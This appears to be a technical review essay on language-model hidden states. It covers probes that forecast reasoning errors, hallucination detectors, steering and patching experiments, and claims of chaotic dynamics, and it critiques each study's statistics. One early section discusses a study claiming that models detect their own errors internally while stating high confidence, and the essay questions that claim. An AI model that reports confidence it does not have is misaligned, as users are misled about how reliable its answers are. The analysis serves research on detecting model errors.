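In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim about early states. They write that models detect their own errors internally but still express confidence. They trained linear probes on 100 competition problems and tested nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The probe for Qwen2.5-3B, applied to the hidden state at the last token of a finished solution, reached an AUROC of 0.953 on 200 other problems.

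To test how early the signal appears, the researchers applied the probe at the end of the first reasoning step. The AUROC was 0.787, or 98% of the 0.800 that the same test gave for whole solutions. However, the test covered only 89 solutions, and the 95% interval for the first step runs from 0.634 to 0.840. The 98% also depends on the low score for whole solutions in this sample, and compared with 0.953, the figure falls to about 83%. For the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the first-step AUROC was 0.686.

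The team then trained a classifier on the words of the first step. It reached 0.590, and they interpret the gap of 0.20 as information that the model conceals. But the classifier's input didn't include the question, whereas the hidden state draws on it through attention, so the gap may largely reflect the question's difficulty. The classifier is also weak because it only weighs how often distinctive words occur.

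The model's stated confidence differed little between right and wrong answers, at 4.87 and 4.55 out of 5. In the paper's example, the model calculates that 52 cows give 260 litres of milk a day and multiplies by 30 to get the total for a week. It rates its confidence at 5, while the probe estimates a 93% chance of error. The model is certainly overconfident here, but a careful reader could find the mistake from the text alone.

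Yuan and colleagues checked for difficulty by sampling five solutions to each of 50 problems and comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem. In the four standard models listed, wrong solutions received higher error scores, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.69, far below 0.95. In the distilled reasoning model, right solutions received the higher error scores, though only 14 problems had both right and wrong solutions. The check used complete solutions, so it doesn't show that the first step contains any information beyond the problem's difficulty.

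### Four attempts to use the signal

Yuan and colleagues next tried to use the probe to improve the answers:

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract the error direction while the model writes (best setting) | 53% → 56% | 60% → 64% |
| Pick one of 12 solutions with the probe instead of at random | 56% → 62% | 72% → 70% |
| Take a majority vote among the 12 | 75% | 75% |
| Ask the model to revise every answer | 60% → 57% | 70% → 67% |
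| Ask for a revision only when the answer is wrong | 60% → 61% | 70% → 71% |
| Replace a hidden state with one from a correct solution | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |
| Blend the two states equally | 65% → 0% | 33% → 7% |

They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", like a thermometer that measures a fever but can't cure it.

The selection test instead suggests that the probe mainly recognises hard problems, not failing attempts. At least one of the 12 solutions was right for 88% of the problems with the smaller model and 91% with the larger one, so better selection could have raised accuracy considerably. A probe that can recognise a failing attempt should have achieved some of that gain, whereas recognising hard problems doesn't help to choose between 12 solutions to the same problem. The test is therefore better evidence of what the probe measures than of cause and effect. Like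 the revision tests, it doesn't change any hidden states.

That leaves steering and patching as the causal tests. The steering rule was

$$h' = h-\alpha\,(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w,$$

where $\hat w$ is the probe's direction. At $\alpha=1$ this removes the component along $\hat w$, and at $\alpha=8$ it reverses the component and makes it seven times as large. The simplified code in the paper fits the probe to standardised coordinates but applies its direction to raw hidden states. If the full code does the same, the size of each push would depend heavily on a few oversized coordinates and not on the probe's estimate of error.

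The patching test shows that inserting a state from another solution can wreck the text. This could happen even if the error signal has no effect, because the inserted state comes from a different sentence. In the same experiment, subtracting the error direction from the larger model's states raised accuracy from 33% to 47%. These percentages are consistent with 5 and 7 correct answers out of 15, a difference too small to support a conclusion either way.

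The probes' performance also depended on the subject. Probes trained on mathematics scored only 0.54 to 0.55 on science questions, so they had not learned a general signal for wrong answers.

### Two answers to the same question

Kirin's study gives the best evidence that an early state can reveal more than how difficult a question is. It uses Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The questions are small logic puzzles. In one, the model is given a few rules and two facts, that the engine doesn't start and that it isn't raining, and must decide whether it follows that a valve is closed.

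The probe read hidden states averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning. Kirin left out solutions that had already stated an answer by then. On the first set of questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far. Kirin then generated 1,164 harder questions to test whether difficulty explained the result, with most of the analysis fixed in advance:

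| Forecast for the second set | AUROC across questions |
| --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and features of the question | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All together | 0.734 |

When the forecast already uses features such as proof length, hidden states add 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. This is a demanding comparison because the baseline also included the correct answer, which no one would know for a new question.

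Each of 73 pairs contained a right and a wrong answer to the same question, and the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of pairs. Question difficulty can't explain this, because it is the same for both answers. But a word-frequency classifier given the same 48 tokens reached 75%, and a fine-tuned text model did about as well as the probe, so the visible text contained much the same information. This is not very surprising, because all attempts at a question have identical hidden states before sampling begins, and any later difference starts with the sampled words.

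The signal seems to reflect haste. In most pairs, the wrong answer came sooner than the right one, and the probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly, compared with 52% of the rest. The result held only for the logic puzzles and one version of the model. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on school mathematics and 57% of the logic pairs correctly with a closely related model, and both intervals included chance.

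### Movement over the whole solution

Instead of training a probe, Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, calculate a score from how far the hidden states move. For each token $t$ and layer $\ell$, they measure the step $d$ from the previous token and the change $c$ from the previous layer. They average the steps over the layers, giving more weight to layers with a large $c$, and then average over the tokens:

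$$\text{StALT}=\operatorname{mean}_t\left(\frac{\sum_\ell e^{c_{t\ell}}\,d_{t\ell}}{\sum_\ell e^{c_{t\ell}}}\right),\qquad c_{t\ell}=\big\|h_t^{(\ell)}-h_t^{(\ell-1)}\big\|,\qquad d_{t\ell}=\big\|h_t^{(\ell)}-h_{t-1}^{(\ell)}\big\|.$$

The exponentials make the weighting extreme. If one layer moves the state by 50 and another by 40, the first gets about 22,000 times as much weight. In practice, StALT may often be the average step length at a single layer.

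In reasoning models, right solutions tend to have higher scores. In Qwen3-0.6B, where the pair first noticed the pattern, the difference is concentrated near the end of the solution. This agrees with the longer late steps that Sun and colleagues found in right solutions. The table compares StALT with a much simpler forecast, which just predicts that shorter solutions are right:

| AUROC (StALT / number of tokens) | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science |
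| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.60 / 0.59 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.68 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.56 / 0.58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.60 / 0.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.56 / 0.79 | 0.54 / 0.54 |

Counting tokens predicts correctness about as well as StALT in most rows and much better in two. StALT still predicted correctness among solutions of similar length, but this was shown only for Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics. Attempts at the same problem weren't compared, so problem difficulty could explain this result too.

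Furuya and Tanimura also changed how much reasoning the model had to do. For Qwen3-4B, StALT rose with reasoning training and rose again with thinking mode switched on. It fell when the prompt supplied part of the reasoning, among both right and wrong solutions. It also fell as the model trained on worked solutions to the test problems, even though accuracy rose slightly. They take these results as support for a link between StALT and internal reasoning. But all of these changes also affect what the model writes, and different words produce steps of different lengths.

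In a stronger test on complete solutions, hidden states had a small advantage over the text. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a probe on the hidden states of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The difference is real but smaller than the 0.05 the team had required in advance.

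### Why some studies find only late signals

Sun and colleagues found that hidden states from the first two steps barely predict success, while late ones predict it well. This seems to contradict the studies with high early scores:

| Study | Early states | Problems | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun and colleagues | Steps 1 and 2 | school-level word problems | 0.61 to 0.63 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Step 1 | competition problems | 0.79 |
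| David | first four tokens | easy and hard competition problems | 0.84 |
| Kirin | prompt and first 48 tokens | logic puzzles, two sets | 0.76 and 0.68 |

The range of difficulty probably accounts for much of the gap. School-level problems resemble each other more than the easiest and hardest competition problems do, so recognising the problem helps less. The choice of features matters less. Subtracting the state at Step 1 from the state at Step 2 could remove information about the question, but Sun and colleagues' classifier scored slightly lower when given both states in full. The studies also used different models, and Yuan and colleagues' result comes from only 89 solutions, so the true figure could be close to 0.63.

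The equal early distances that Sun and colleagues measured don't rule out an early signal either. Two sets of steps can have the same average length but point in different directions, and a probe can use that difference.

Late states have two advantages over early ones for predicting the outcome. First, the model may already have written its answer. Kirin found that 56% of one set of logic solutions stated the correct conclusion before the line reserved for the final answer, so a probe just before that line may be checking an answer rather than forecasting one. Second, late states come after mistakes that the model hadn't yet made in the early ones. Subhnil and colleagues sampled new continuations from many points in each wrong solution to find where the chance of success disappeared. More than half of the wrong solutions had almost no chance from the start. Most of the rest lost their chance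 at a particular step, usually late in the solution, but some could still have succeeded at every point tested.

Predicting that a solution is likely to be wrong doesn't show where it failed. With the larger model, the probe missed 81% of the solutions spoiled at a particular step, even when given the whole solution. No single probe located that step better than a rule based only on the solution's length.

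### What "the model already knows" would require

A probe can predict with certainty that a model will fail only once the failure is settled. The hidden state depends only on the text so far, so if half of the continuations from some point succeed, a probe at that point cannot determine whether the one the model writes will succeed. Such points are common on problems of medium difficulty. Bulut took 148 cases in which some of four continuations had succeeded and others had failed, and sampled four more for each. In 55 cases, between three and five of the eight continuations succeeded, so an early probe could at best forecast the odds.

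Being able to forecast success doesn't mean the model already has the answer. Afzal and colleagues interrupted Llama halfway through its reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In each of the three collections, only 28 to 42 of 100 answers matched those it gave when allowed to finish.

"Knowing" also suggests that the model can use the information, which a probe does not show. A probe reads hidden states from outside, much as a blood test can predict diabetes in a patient who has no idea anything is wrong. Dong and colleagues found that probes predicted response length far better than the models did when asked. Kirin does not claim that Ouro-RLTT can access what the probe finds, and seven ways of steering with related directions brought no consistent improvement.

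A convincing test would sample many attempts at each problem, with enough tokens to finish each one. The probe would have to separate right from wrong attempts at the same problem more accurately than a strong model reading the same text. Researchers would then shift the hidden state along the probe's direction without changing the text. If the model uses the information the probe detects, a shift towards "wrong" should make it check its work more often or report less confidence, while a random shift of the same size should not.

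## Detector studies: finding hallucinations from hidden-state paths

A language model hallucinates when it writes something fluent that is false, or that the documents in its prompt don't support. Hallucination detectors assess text the model has already written, either as a finished answer or token by token, whereas the probes in forecasting studies predict failures before the model writes them. The last hidden state of a finished answer can include information from every earlier word through attention, so a detector that uses the whole path has to outperform a probe on one well-chosen state.

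To label hallucinations, some studies have the model read ready-made true and false sentences, while others let the model answer and then use a second model or a set of reference answers to decide whether it was right. Ready-made answers are risky because the true and false ones may differ in style. *PARALLAX* (2026) gives the example of MedHallu, a medical dataset whose answers GPT-4 wrote while seeing the reference answer. A direction fitted to these answers measures agreement with the surface text rather than hallucination.

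### When the last token gives nothing away

The usual probe reads the last token's hidden state. *HD-NDEs* (2025) illustrates how this can fail, using two answers to one question that differ only in the middle. On a plot of one principal component, the answers' hidden states are identical until the first different word, then move apart, and are nearly the same again by the last few tokens. They may still differ in other directions, but a last-layer state mainly serves to predict the next token, and much the same text could follow "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

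The proposed detector reads all the last-layer states in order. It reduces each one to 1,024 principal components, $y_t$, and updates a memory vector $z_t$ with a neural controlled differential equation, or CDE. With one simple step per token, the update is

$$z_{t+1}=z_t+f(z_t)\,(y_{t+1}-y_t),$$

where $f$ is a trained network that outputs a matrix. A linear classifier then turns the memory into a probability that the text is false. In this form the detector is a recurrent network. The continuous version also draws a smooth curve between successive tokens, although the language model has no states there.

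The table compares the CDE with SAPLMA, a small neural network that reads the last token's state, and Probe@Exact, which reads states at the tokens likely to contain the answer. Each AUROC is an average over six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

| Text | SAPLMA | Probe@Exact | Neural CDE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statements about companies | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Scientific facts | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
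| Statements about cities | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Statements about inventions | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| HaluEval (question answering) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Natural Questions | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Gains on TriviaQA, the remaining question set, were also small. Much of this pattern comes from how the team chose the texts. For the four statement sets, GPT-4o reversed each sentence's meaning while changing as few words as possible. For the question sets, the team picked the true and false answers that differed most in wording, which makes the last token more informative.

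Choosing a better layer for SAPLMA doesn't close its gap with the CDE on the statements. With Vicuna-13B on statements about companies, SAPLMA improved from 0.68 at the last layer to 0.71 at the best of five layers, while the CDE reached 0.82. Choosing better tokens might close the gap, since the baselines don't include an average over all the tokens or an ordinary recurrent network. The result therefore shows that reading more tokens helps, but not that their order matters.

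The edits may also be detectable from their wording. If many of them add a negation, as in the earth example, a detector could learn to rely on the word "not", which would also work on new subjects. A version of the detector that adds random noise to the equation scored 0.84 on inventions after training on the other three subjects, compared with 0.65 for SAPLMA. A classifier trained only on the words would show how much of this gain comes from negation.

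### Grouping states into symbols

An earlier detector reads answers that the models wrote themselves. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PoLLMgraph*, reduced each token's hidden state to one of about 250 symbols by clustering, so that an answer became a sequence $o_1,\dots,o_n$. They used a fine-tuned GPT-3 model to label the answers, then fitted one Markov model to the true answers and one to the false ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a label $y$ for a new answer:

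$$P(y\mid o_{1:n})\propto P(y)\,P(o_1\mid y)\prod_{t=2}^{n}P(o_t\mid o_{t-1},y).$$

Suppose symbol B follows symbol A 60% of the time in false answers and 20% of the time in true ones. If both kinds of answer are equally common, one step from A to B raises the probability that an answer is false from 50% to 75%, and a second raises it to 90%.

With Gaussian clusters, this detector reached AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.73 on TruthfulQA with four models, against 0.64 to 0.67 for a SAPLMA-style probe. A second version, based on a hidden Markov model with 100 hidden states, did much better, at 0.83 to 0.88. Zhu and colleagues credit the advantage over other detectors to information about the sequence. But to score an answer, the second version makes a simplifying assumption that removes the link between successive hidden states. The formula then reduces to

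$$P(y\mid o_{1:n})\propto P(y)\prod_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{s}P(s\mid y)\,P(o_t\mid s).$$

This product does not depend on the order of the tokens. The version that scores transitions reached about 0.72, and the one that ignores order when scoring reached about 0.85. Order still helped define the hidden states during training.

The detector can also miss a blatant falsehood. When Alpaca-13B wrote that Barack Obama was born in Kenya, no word received a score above 0.03.

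### The first token of a false span

Flagging false words as they appear is harder than judging a whole answer. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators marked the hallucinated words. They recomputed next-token scores for three Llama 2 chat models and Mistral 7B, then tested how well simple measures, such as entropy, separated hallucinated tokens from the rest.

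For the first token of a false span, entropy had an AUROC of nearly 0.8. For later tokens in the span, every measure was only slightly above 0.5. A made-up surname that takes several tokens would fit this pattern, because there are many options for the first token and few for the rest. Ordinary text showed no similar pattern at matching positions. The first-token signal also varied a lot between responses, so a fixed threshold may work badly on some of them.

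Most of a false span is therefore almost invisible to a detector that looks at each token's uncertainty separately. The median span had six to eight tokens. If the later tokens in a seven-token span score 0.52, the average over the span is

$$\frac{0.8+6\times0.52}{7}\approx0.56.$$

A detector could do better if it still used the first sign of a hallucination when scoring later tokens. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a detector that combines several signals and carries the evidence forward in this way. Such a detector also has to detect where the hallucinated span ends, or it will flag the correct text that follows.

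Snel and Oh didn't test hidden states, though they expect them to strengthen the effect. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) points out that a probe can score a hidden state before the model outputs the next token, and that this takes little time compared with generation. The probe can flag a risky position this early, but it needs the next hidden state to judge the sampled word. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that the best position to probe depends on model size.

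### Basins across the layers

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, propose that hallucinations occur when hidden states fall into a region from which they can't escape. They average the states for uninformative prompts, such as "Hello", to get a centre $\mu^{(\ell)}$ at each layer, and define the basin as all states within a distance $r$ of it. If every layer shrinks the distance to the centre by a factor $\alpha<1$, then after $k$ layers

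$$\|h^{(\ell+k)}-\mu^{(\ell+k)}\|\le\alpha^k r.$$

With $\alpha=0.9$, ten layers reduce the distance to about a third. This trapping happens across the layers of a single forward pass. The next token starts from its own embedding, so the argument doesn't show that a model that has begun a false statement will keep continuing it in later tokens.

Their detector tests even less of the theory. It takes the last token's state at one layer and compares its distance from the average true answer with its distance from the average false one. It is therefore a single-state probe, and its centres come from labelled answers instead of uninformative prompts. The AUROCs depend heavily on the task:

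| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSiQue (multi-step questions) | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HaluEval questions | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| HaluEval summaries | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The perfect scores come from layers 1 and 3. A model has done very little processing by then, so the detector may be picking up a difference in wording or format. In a smaller test with Llama 3.1 8B, the detector scored 0.57 on HaluEval questions and 0.94 on TruthfulQA, reversing the order of the two tasks. This contradicts the claim in the paper's discussion that TruthfulQA scores stay near 0.5 in all models.

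The theory also has trouble explaining why tasks differ. It gives a lower bound on how much more true answers vary than false ones, $C\log(|A|+1)$, where $|A|$ is the number of valid answers. This bound is lowest for questions with one answer and highest for summaries, but the measured ratios are higher for questions (1.8 to 10) than for summaries (1.0 to 1.5). The bound could still hold if $C$ changed from task to task, but then it wouldn't predict how the tasks differ. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) contrasts the basin account with its own approach, which patches hidden states in runs of the same prompt to test cause and effect.

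### Putting token order back in

*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) provides the most direct test of token order. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote ten answers to each question in four collections, and an answer counted as right if it was close enough to a reference answer. The paper's detector, LOTUS, uses nine middle layers. For each coordinate, it records the maximum and the 5th and 95th percentiles over the answer's tokens, and the same two percentiles for the change from layer to layer. A tensor decomposition then finds the main patterns across layers and across coordinates separately, compressing these statistics to 896 numbers for a standard classifier.

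None of these summaries depends on token order. To restore some of that order, Sharma and colleagues split each answer into two, four or eight consecutive parts and summarized each part separately. This raised AUROC by at most 0.004 in four tests. Using eight parts without compression along the token axis lowered the scores by 0.001 to 0.015. Replacing extremes with averages raised AUROC by at most 0.005. A single layer performed about as well as the nine layers together, with AUROCs from 0.013 lower to 0.007 higher. The answers had at most 64 tokens, so order could matter more in longer text.

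LOTUS also beat ACT-ViT, a small transformer that keeps a coarse version of the token order, in six of eight comparisons. ACT-ViT did better on TriviaQA, the largest collection, by 0.011 for Qwen and 0.031 for Llama. Replacing LOTUS's random forest with logistic regression nearly closed the gap for Qwen (0.925 against ACT-ViT's 0.928), but most of the gap remained for Llama. With almost 100,000 training and test answers per model, a detector that keeps token order may learn something extra. Storing the states for ACT-ViT took 106 to 122 gigabytes, compared with about 30 for LOTUS.

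LOTUS can also separate right from wrong answers to the same question, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.88 in the four tests that measured this. Question difficulty can't explain these scores. The comparison doesn't include a classifier that reads the answers as text, so some of the information LOTUS uses may be visible in the wording.

### Detector families under the same conditions

Published AUROCs are hard to compare because each team uses its own prompts, models and labels. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) ran 16 detectors on the same answers to prompts from 17 datasets and used GPT-4o-mini to label each answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention. By default, the detectors that use hidden states received the average of those states over the answer's tokens. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B. Perplexity measures how improbable the answer's words were under the model, SelfCheck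 looks for contradictions with five additional answers, and ICR Probe tracks changes from layer to layer.

| Task | Perplexity | SelfCheck | SAPLMA | ICR Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question answering | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Answers from supplied documents | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Summaries | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Code | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
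| Tool use | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.93 | 0.61 |

A simple classifier on averaged states ranks first in every row, while the detector built on layer dynamics ranks last in most. Using hidden states doesn't guarantee a good result, though. On Llama 3.2 3B, detectors that use internal states averaged 0.659 over all tasks, slightly below the 0.665 for detectors that use only token probabilities. Li and colleagues didn't include the neural differential equations or the Markov models in this comparison.

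A single state can also become more useful for detection if the model gathers the right information into it. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) inserts a few trained vectors, typically about five, into the input and runs the unchanged model over the question and answer. The model's attention gathers information from the sequence into one state at the end, and a linear probe reads that state. For Qwen3-8B, this raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86 on TriviaQA, from 0.78 to 0.84 on school mathematics and from 0.70 to 0.73 on medical questions. PEP reliably beat the ordinary probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

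The trained vectors also worked before the model had written an answer, and in eight of nine cases they beat the ordinary probe that used the finished answer. Much of the score may therefore reflect which questions are hard. The method takes more computation than a probe on stored states. Training took about 85 minutes on one graphics processor for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and about 27 hours for the 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics.

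### Losses on new questions, datasets and models

Some high scores depend on familiar questions. If a team collects ten answers per question and puts 75% of the answers in the training set at random, about 94% of questions end up in both training and test data. Sharma and colleagues found that this raised AUROCs by anything from less than 0.01 to just over 0.13, depending on the detector and dataset, compared with keeping each question on one side. The table shows several kinds of change:

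| What is new | Detector | Familiar | New |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The questions | LOTUS, Qwen on Natural Questions | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| The subject, with similar sentences | Differential equation with noise, Vicuna-13B | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| The dataset | Hidden Markov model, Alpaca-13B on TruthfulQA | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| The model, after alignment | LOTUS, from Qwen to Llama on TyDiQA | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| The model, without alignment | LOTUS, from Qwen to Llama on TyDiQA | 0.82 | 0.49 |

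Alignment means fitting a linear map between the two models' features on unlabelled answers. Without this map, scores fell sharply because the same coordinate represents different things in each model. The transferred detectors did no better than guessing on TyDiQA, at 0.44 and 0.49, but reached 0.58 and 0.64 on TruthfulQA.

Larger changes of task can remove almost all of the signal. Mrykhin and Malykh trained detectors for Gemma 3 12B on two of their three datasets and tested them on the third. The ordinary probe scored 0.51 to 0.57, and the probe with trained vectors scored 0.52 to 0.63. Reading the sequence better doesn't help much if the detector has learned features specific to the task.

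### When sequence information is worth its cost

For short finished answers, the average or maximum of the hidden states across tokens at a good middle layer is a strong first choice. The model has already computed these states while generating the answer, and also using their order has improved the AUROC by at most 0.005 in direct tests. A probe on the last token alone is riskier, especially when the false words come early and the ending is ordinary. The neural differential equation handles such cases better, but it takes about twice as long to train as SAPLMA and has not yet outperformed a simple average of the same states.

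Token order is more clearly useful in token-by-token monitoring, where the first false token carries a detectable signal and the following ones carry almost none. Even there, a running score that rises at the signal and fades over the next ten tokens might be enough. Long answers are the main untested case. A fair test would use the models' own text, keep all answers to a question in either the training set or the test set, and compare each sequence detector with the same detector trained on shuffled tokens.

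## Interventions: perturbing and transplanting hidden states

Wrong solutions tend to end with shorter steps between hidden states, but the short steps may not cause the errors. A model that has gone wrong may also finish in briefer, more formulaic wording, which could shorten the steps by itself. Collecting more solutions can't settle the question, because the text differs from path to path. Researchers can learn more by changing the hidden states while keeping the text so far the same, then checking what the model writes next.

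A change to one token's hidden state can affect later text in two ways. First, the layers above compute different keys and values for that token, which later tokens attend to through the cache. Second, the change can make the model generate a different next token. A change to the last layer's output can affect later text only in the second way, because no layer above it computes keys and values from that state.

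A probe can predict whether an answer will be right without providing a direction that improves it. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters to combine six numbers to reach a target, backtracking from dead ends. By the end of a solution, linear probes predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. The team then pushed the activations along "correctness" directions found in three ways, one of which directly optimised for right answers. In the main test on 256 puzzles, no setting fixed more than five wrong answers, and the settings that fixed five also made three or four right answers wrong. Yuan and colleagues' error direction gave similarly little control in larger models.

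The point where a signal is easiest to read may not be the best place to intervene. *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3.1 8B early in its reasoning was often more effective than steering it later, although later phases were easier to classify as right or wrong.

### Tiny noise and sudden divergence

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially while the system stays within bounds:

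$$\|\delta(t)\|\approx\|\delta(0)\|\,e^{\lambda t}.$$

Here $\delta(t)$ is the difference between two paths after $t$ steps, and $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. If $\lambda$ were 0.1 per token, a difference of one millionth would grow tenfold every 23 tokens and reach 1 after about 138 tokens.

Jaca and colleagues looked for such growth in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. They added random noise with a length of about 0.0004 to the embeddings of prompts such as a request for a review of interstellar propulsion. The model wrote its answers with greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling, and the team compared the last layer's hidden states between runs.

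In about 90% of pairs, the two runs began with the same text. The difference between their hidden states stayed small, and sometimes shrank, until one token differed. The paths then separated abruptly. The other 10% followed other patterns.

Greedy decoding explains why the change is sudden. If the top token's logit leads by 0.5, a disturbance that shifts the gap by 0.001 doesn't change which token is chosen. If the lead is only 0.0005, the same disturbance can change the token, and from then on the two runs have different contexts. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) studied such near-ties in Llama 3.1 8B in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*. They adjusted an input until the top two tokens had almost equal logits, then moved it over a grid in steps of $10^{-10}$. The top token differed between neighbouring grid points about 16% of the time, so rounding errors alone can decide the next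 token at a near-tie.

### Is this chaos?

Jaca and colleagues' results show that greedily decoded text can be very sensitive to tiny changes. They don't show that small differences grow exponentially, because the difference between the paths doesn't grow steadily while the texts match and is no longer small once they differ. The team acknowledges that exponential curves fit poorly, so they also count the tokens until the first mismatch. They argue that sudden separation is what chaos looks like in a system with discrete steps.

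A much simpler system would behave the same way, though. If a program looked up each next word in a huge table with an entry for every possible text so far, changing one word could send it to an unrelated continuation without a small difference gradually growing.

The team also calculated that, within one forward pass, attention and MLP updates in every layer can amplify small disturbances in the most sensitive directions. The actual disturbances they tracked grew in the early layers, levelled off, and shrank near the end. They repeated this layer analysis on a second model, Phi-4-mini, but the findings about paths across tokens come only from the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

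Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, shows what stronger evidence looks like. Instead of choosing a token, his system feeds back the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

$$x_{t+1}=\sum_w p(w\mid x_t)\,e_w,$$

where $e_w$ is the embedding of token $w$. The prompt stays fixed, and each new average replaces the last one, so the context never grows. Small differences can now persist without having to flip a token. Jones measured positive Lyapunov exponents at some temperatures and steering strengths, in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. At other settings the system settled into a repeating loop. A transformer can therefore be part of a chaotic system, but Jones stresses that ordinary text generation, with its growing context, is a different system.

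### How the difference survives

To find out how the hidden difference persists, Jaca and colleagues limited attention to the most recent $w$ tokens:

| Attention window | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| One token | the runs never diverged |
| Very small | they diverged almost at once |
| Medium | they never diverged |
| Large | they diverged after a delay |

The team concludes that attention carries the disturbance forward. Some version of this result was certain, because only attention moves information between tokens in a transformer. The stability at medium windows is more informative. Each layer can reach back $w-1$ tokens, so if the limit applies in all 28 layers, no state depends on anything more than $28(w-1)$ tokens earlier. With a window of 11, that is 280 tokens. If both runs write the same tokens for that long, the noisy prompt no longer has an effect and the two paths become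 identical.

This also suggests a test that the study did not include. When the two runs first produce different words, a researcher could force the second run to use the first run's word. If the paths then stay close, the difference in written words caused the separation.

### Recurrence plots and dimension

A recurrence plot is a grid that shows when a path comes back near an earlier position. The square in row $i$ and column $j$ is black if

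$$\|h_i-h_j\|<\varepsilon,$$

or if another measure of distance, such as cosine distance, falls below the threshold. If states 50 to 55 resemble states 10 to 15 in the same order, the plot shows a short diagonal line.

Jaca and colleagues set the threshold so that a fixed 3% or 5% of squares were black. The first layer gave mostly isolated points. Deeper layers gave many short diagonals, which the team compares to the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos. Stripes appeared where the model wrote lists with a regular format, and blocks appeared where the text stayed on one subject.

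Ordinary features of language could produce all of these patterns. If a model writes "one of the most important" twice, its hidden states may follow similar paths for five tokens and then diverge when the wording changes. A good control would run human-written articles through the model. The model didn't choose those words, so any similar diagonals would come from the language and not from the way the model generates text.

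The team's estimates of correlation dimension have the same weakness. First-layer states looked much like random vectors, apart from repeated tokens, while last-layer states under greedy decoding followed a pattern the team considers consistent with low-dimensional chaos. The pattern broke down when the model sampled at a temperature of 0.6. But greedy text tends to be more repetitive, which by itself lowers the dimension. The context limit of 3,096 tokens also prevents the estimate from reliably exceeding about 7. The team treats the dimension as an indicator of structure, not an exact value.

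### Smoother curves for sentences

The team also split the answers into sentences and converted each sentence to a vector with a separate embedding model. By this measure, the runs separated more gradually. Two answers may remain similar in meaning for a while after their wording diverges. Sentence vectors also combine many tokens, which smooths the curve.

Distances between single hidden states were noisy and often tracked differences in meaning poorly, while windows of several states gave clearer curves. Jaca and colleagues conclude that a single hidden state summarizes the system poorly and that the real state is spread over the whole context. This conclusion agrees with the theory but weakens their comparison with the Lorenz system, in which each point on the path is a complete state.

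### Transplanting one hidden state

Adding noise to a hidden state shows that a tiny change can alter the text, but not what information the state contains. To study that information, researchers copy a hidden state from one run of the model into another, a method called activation patching.

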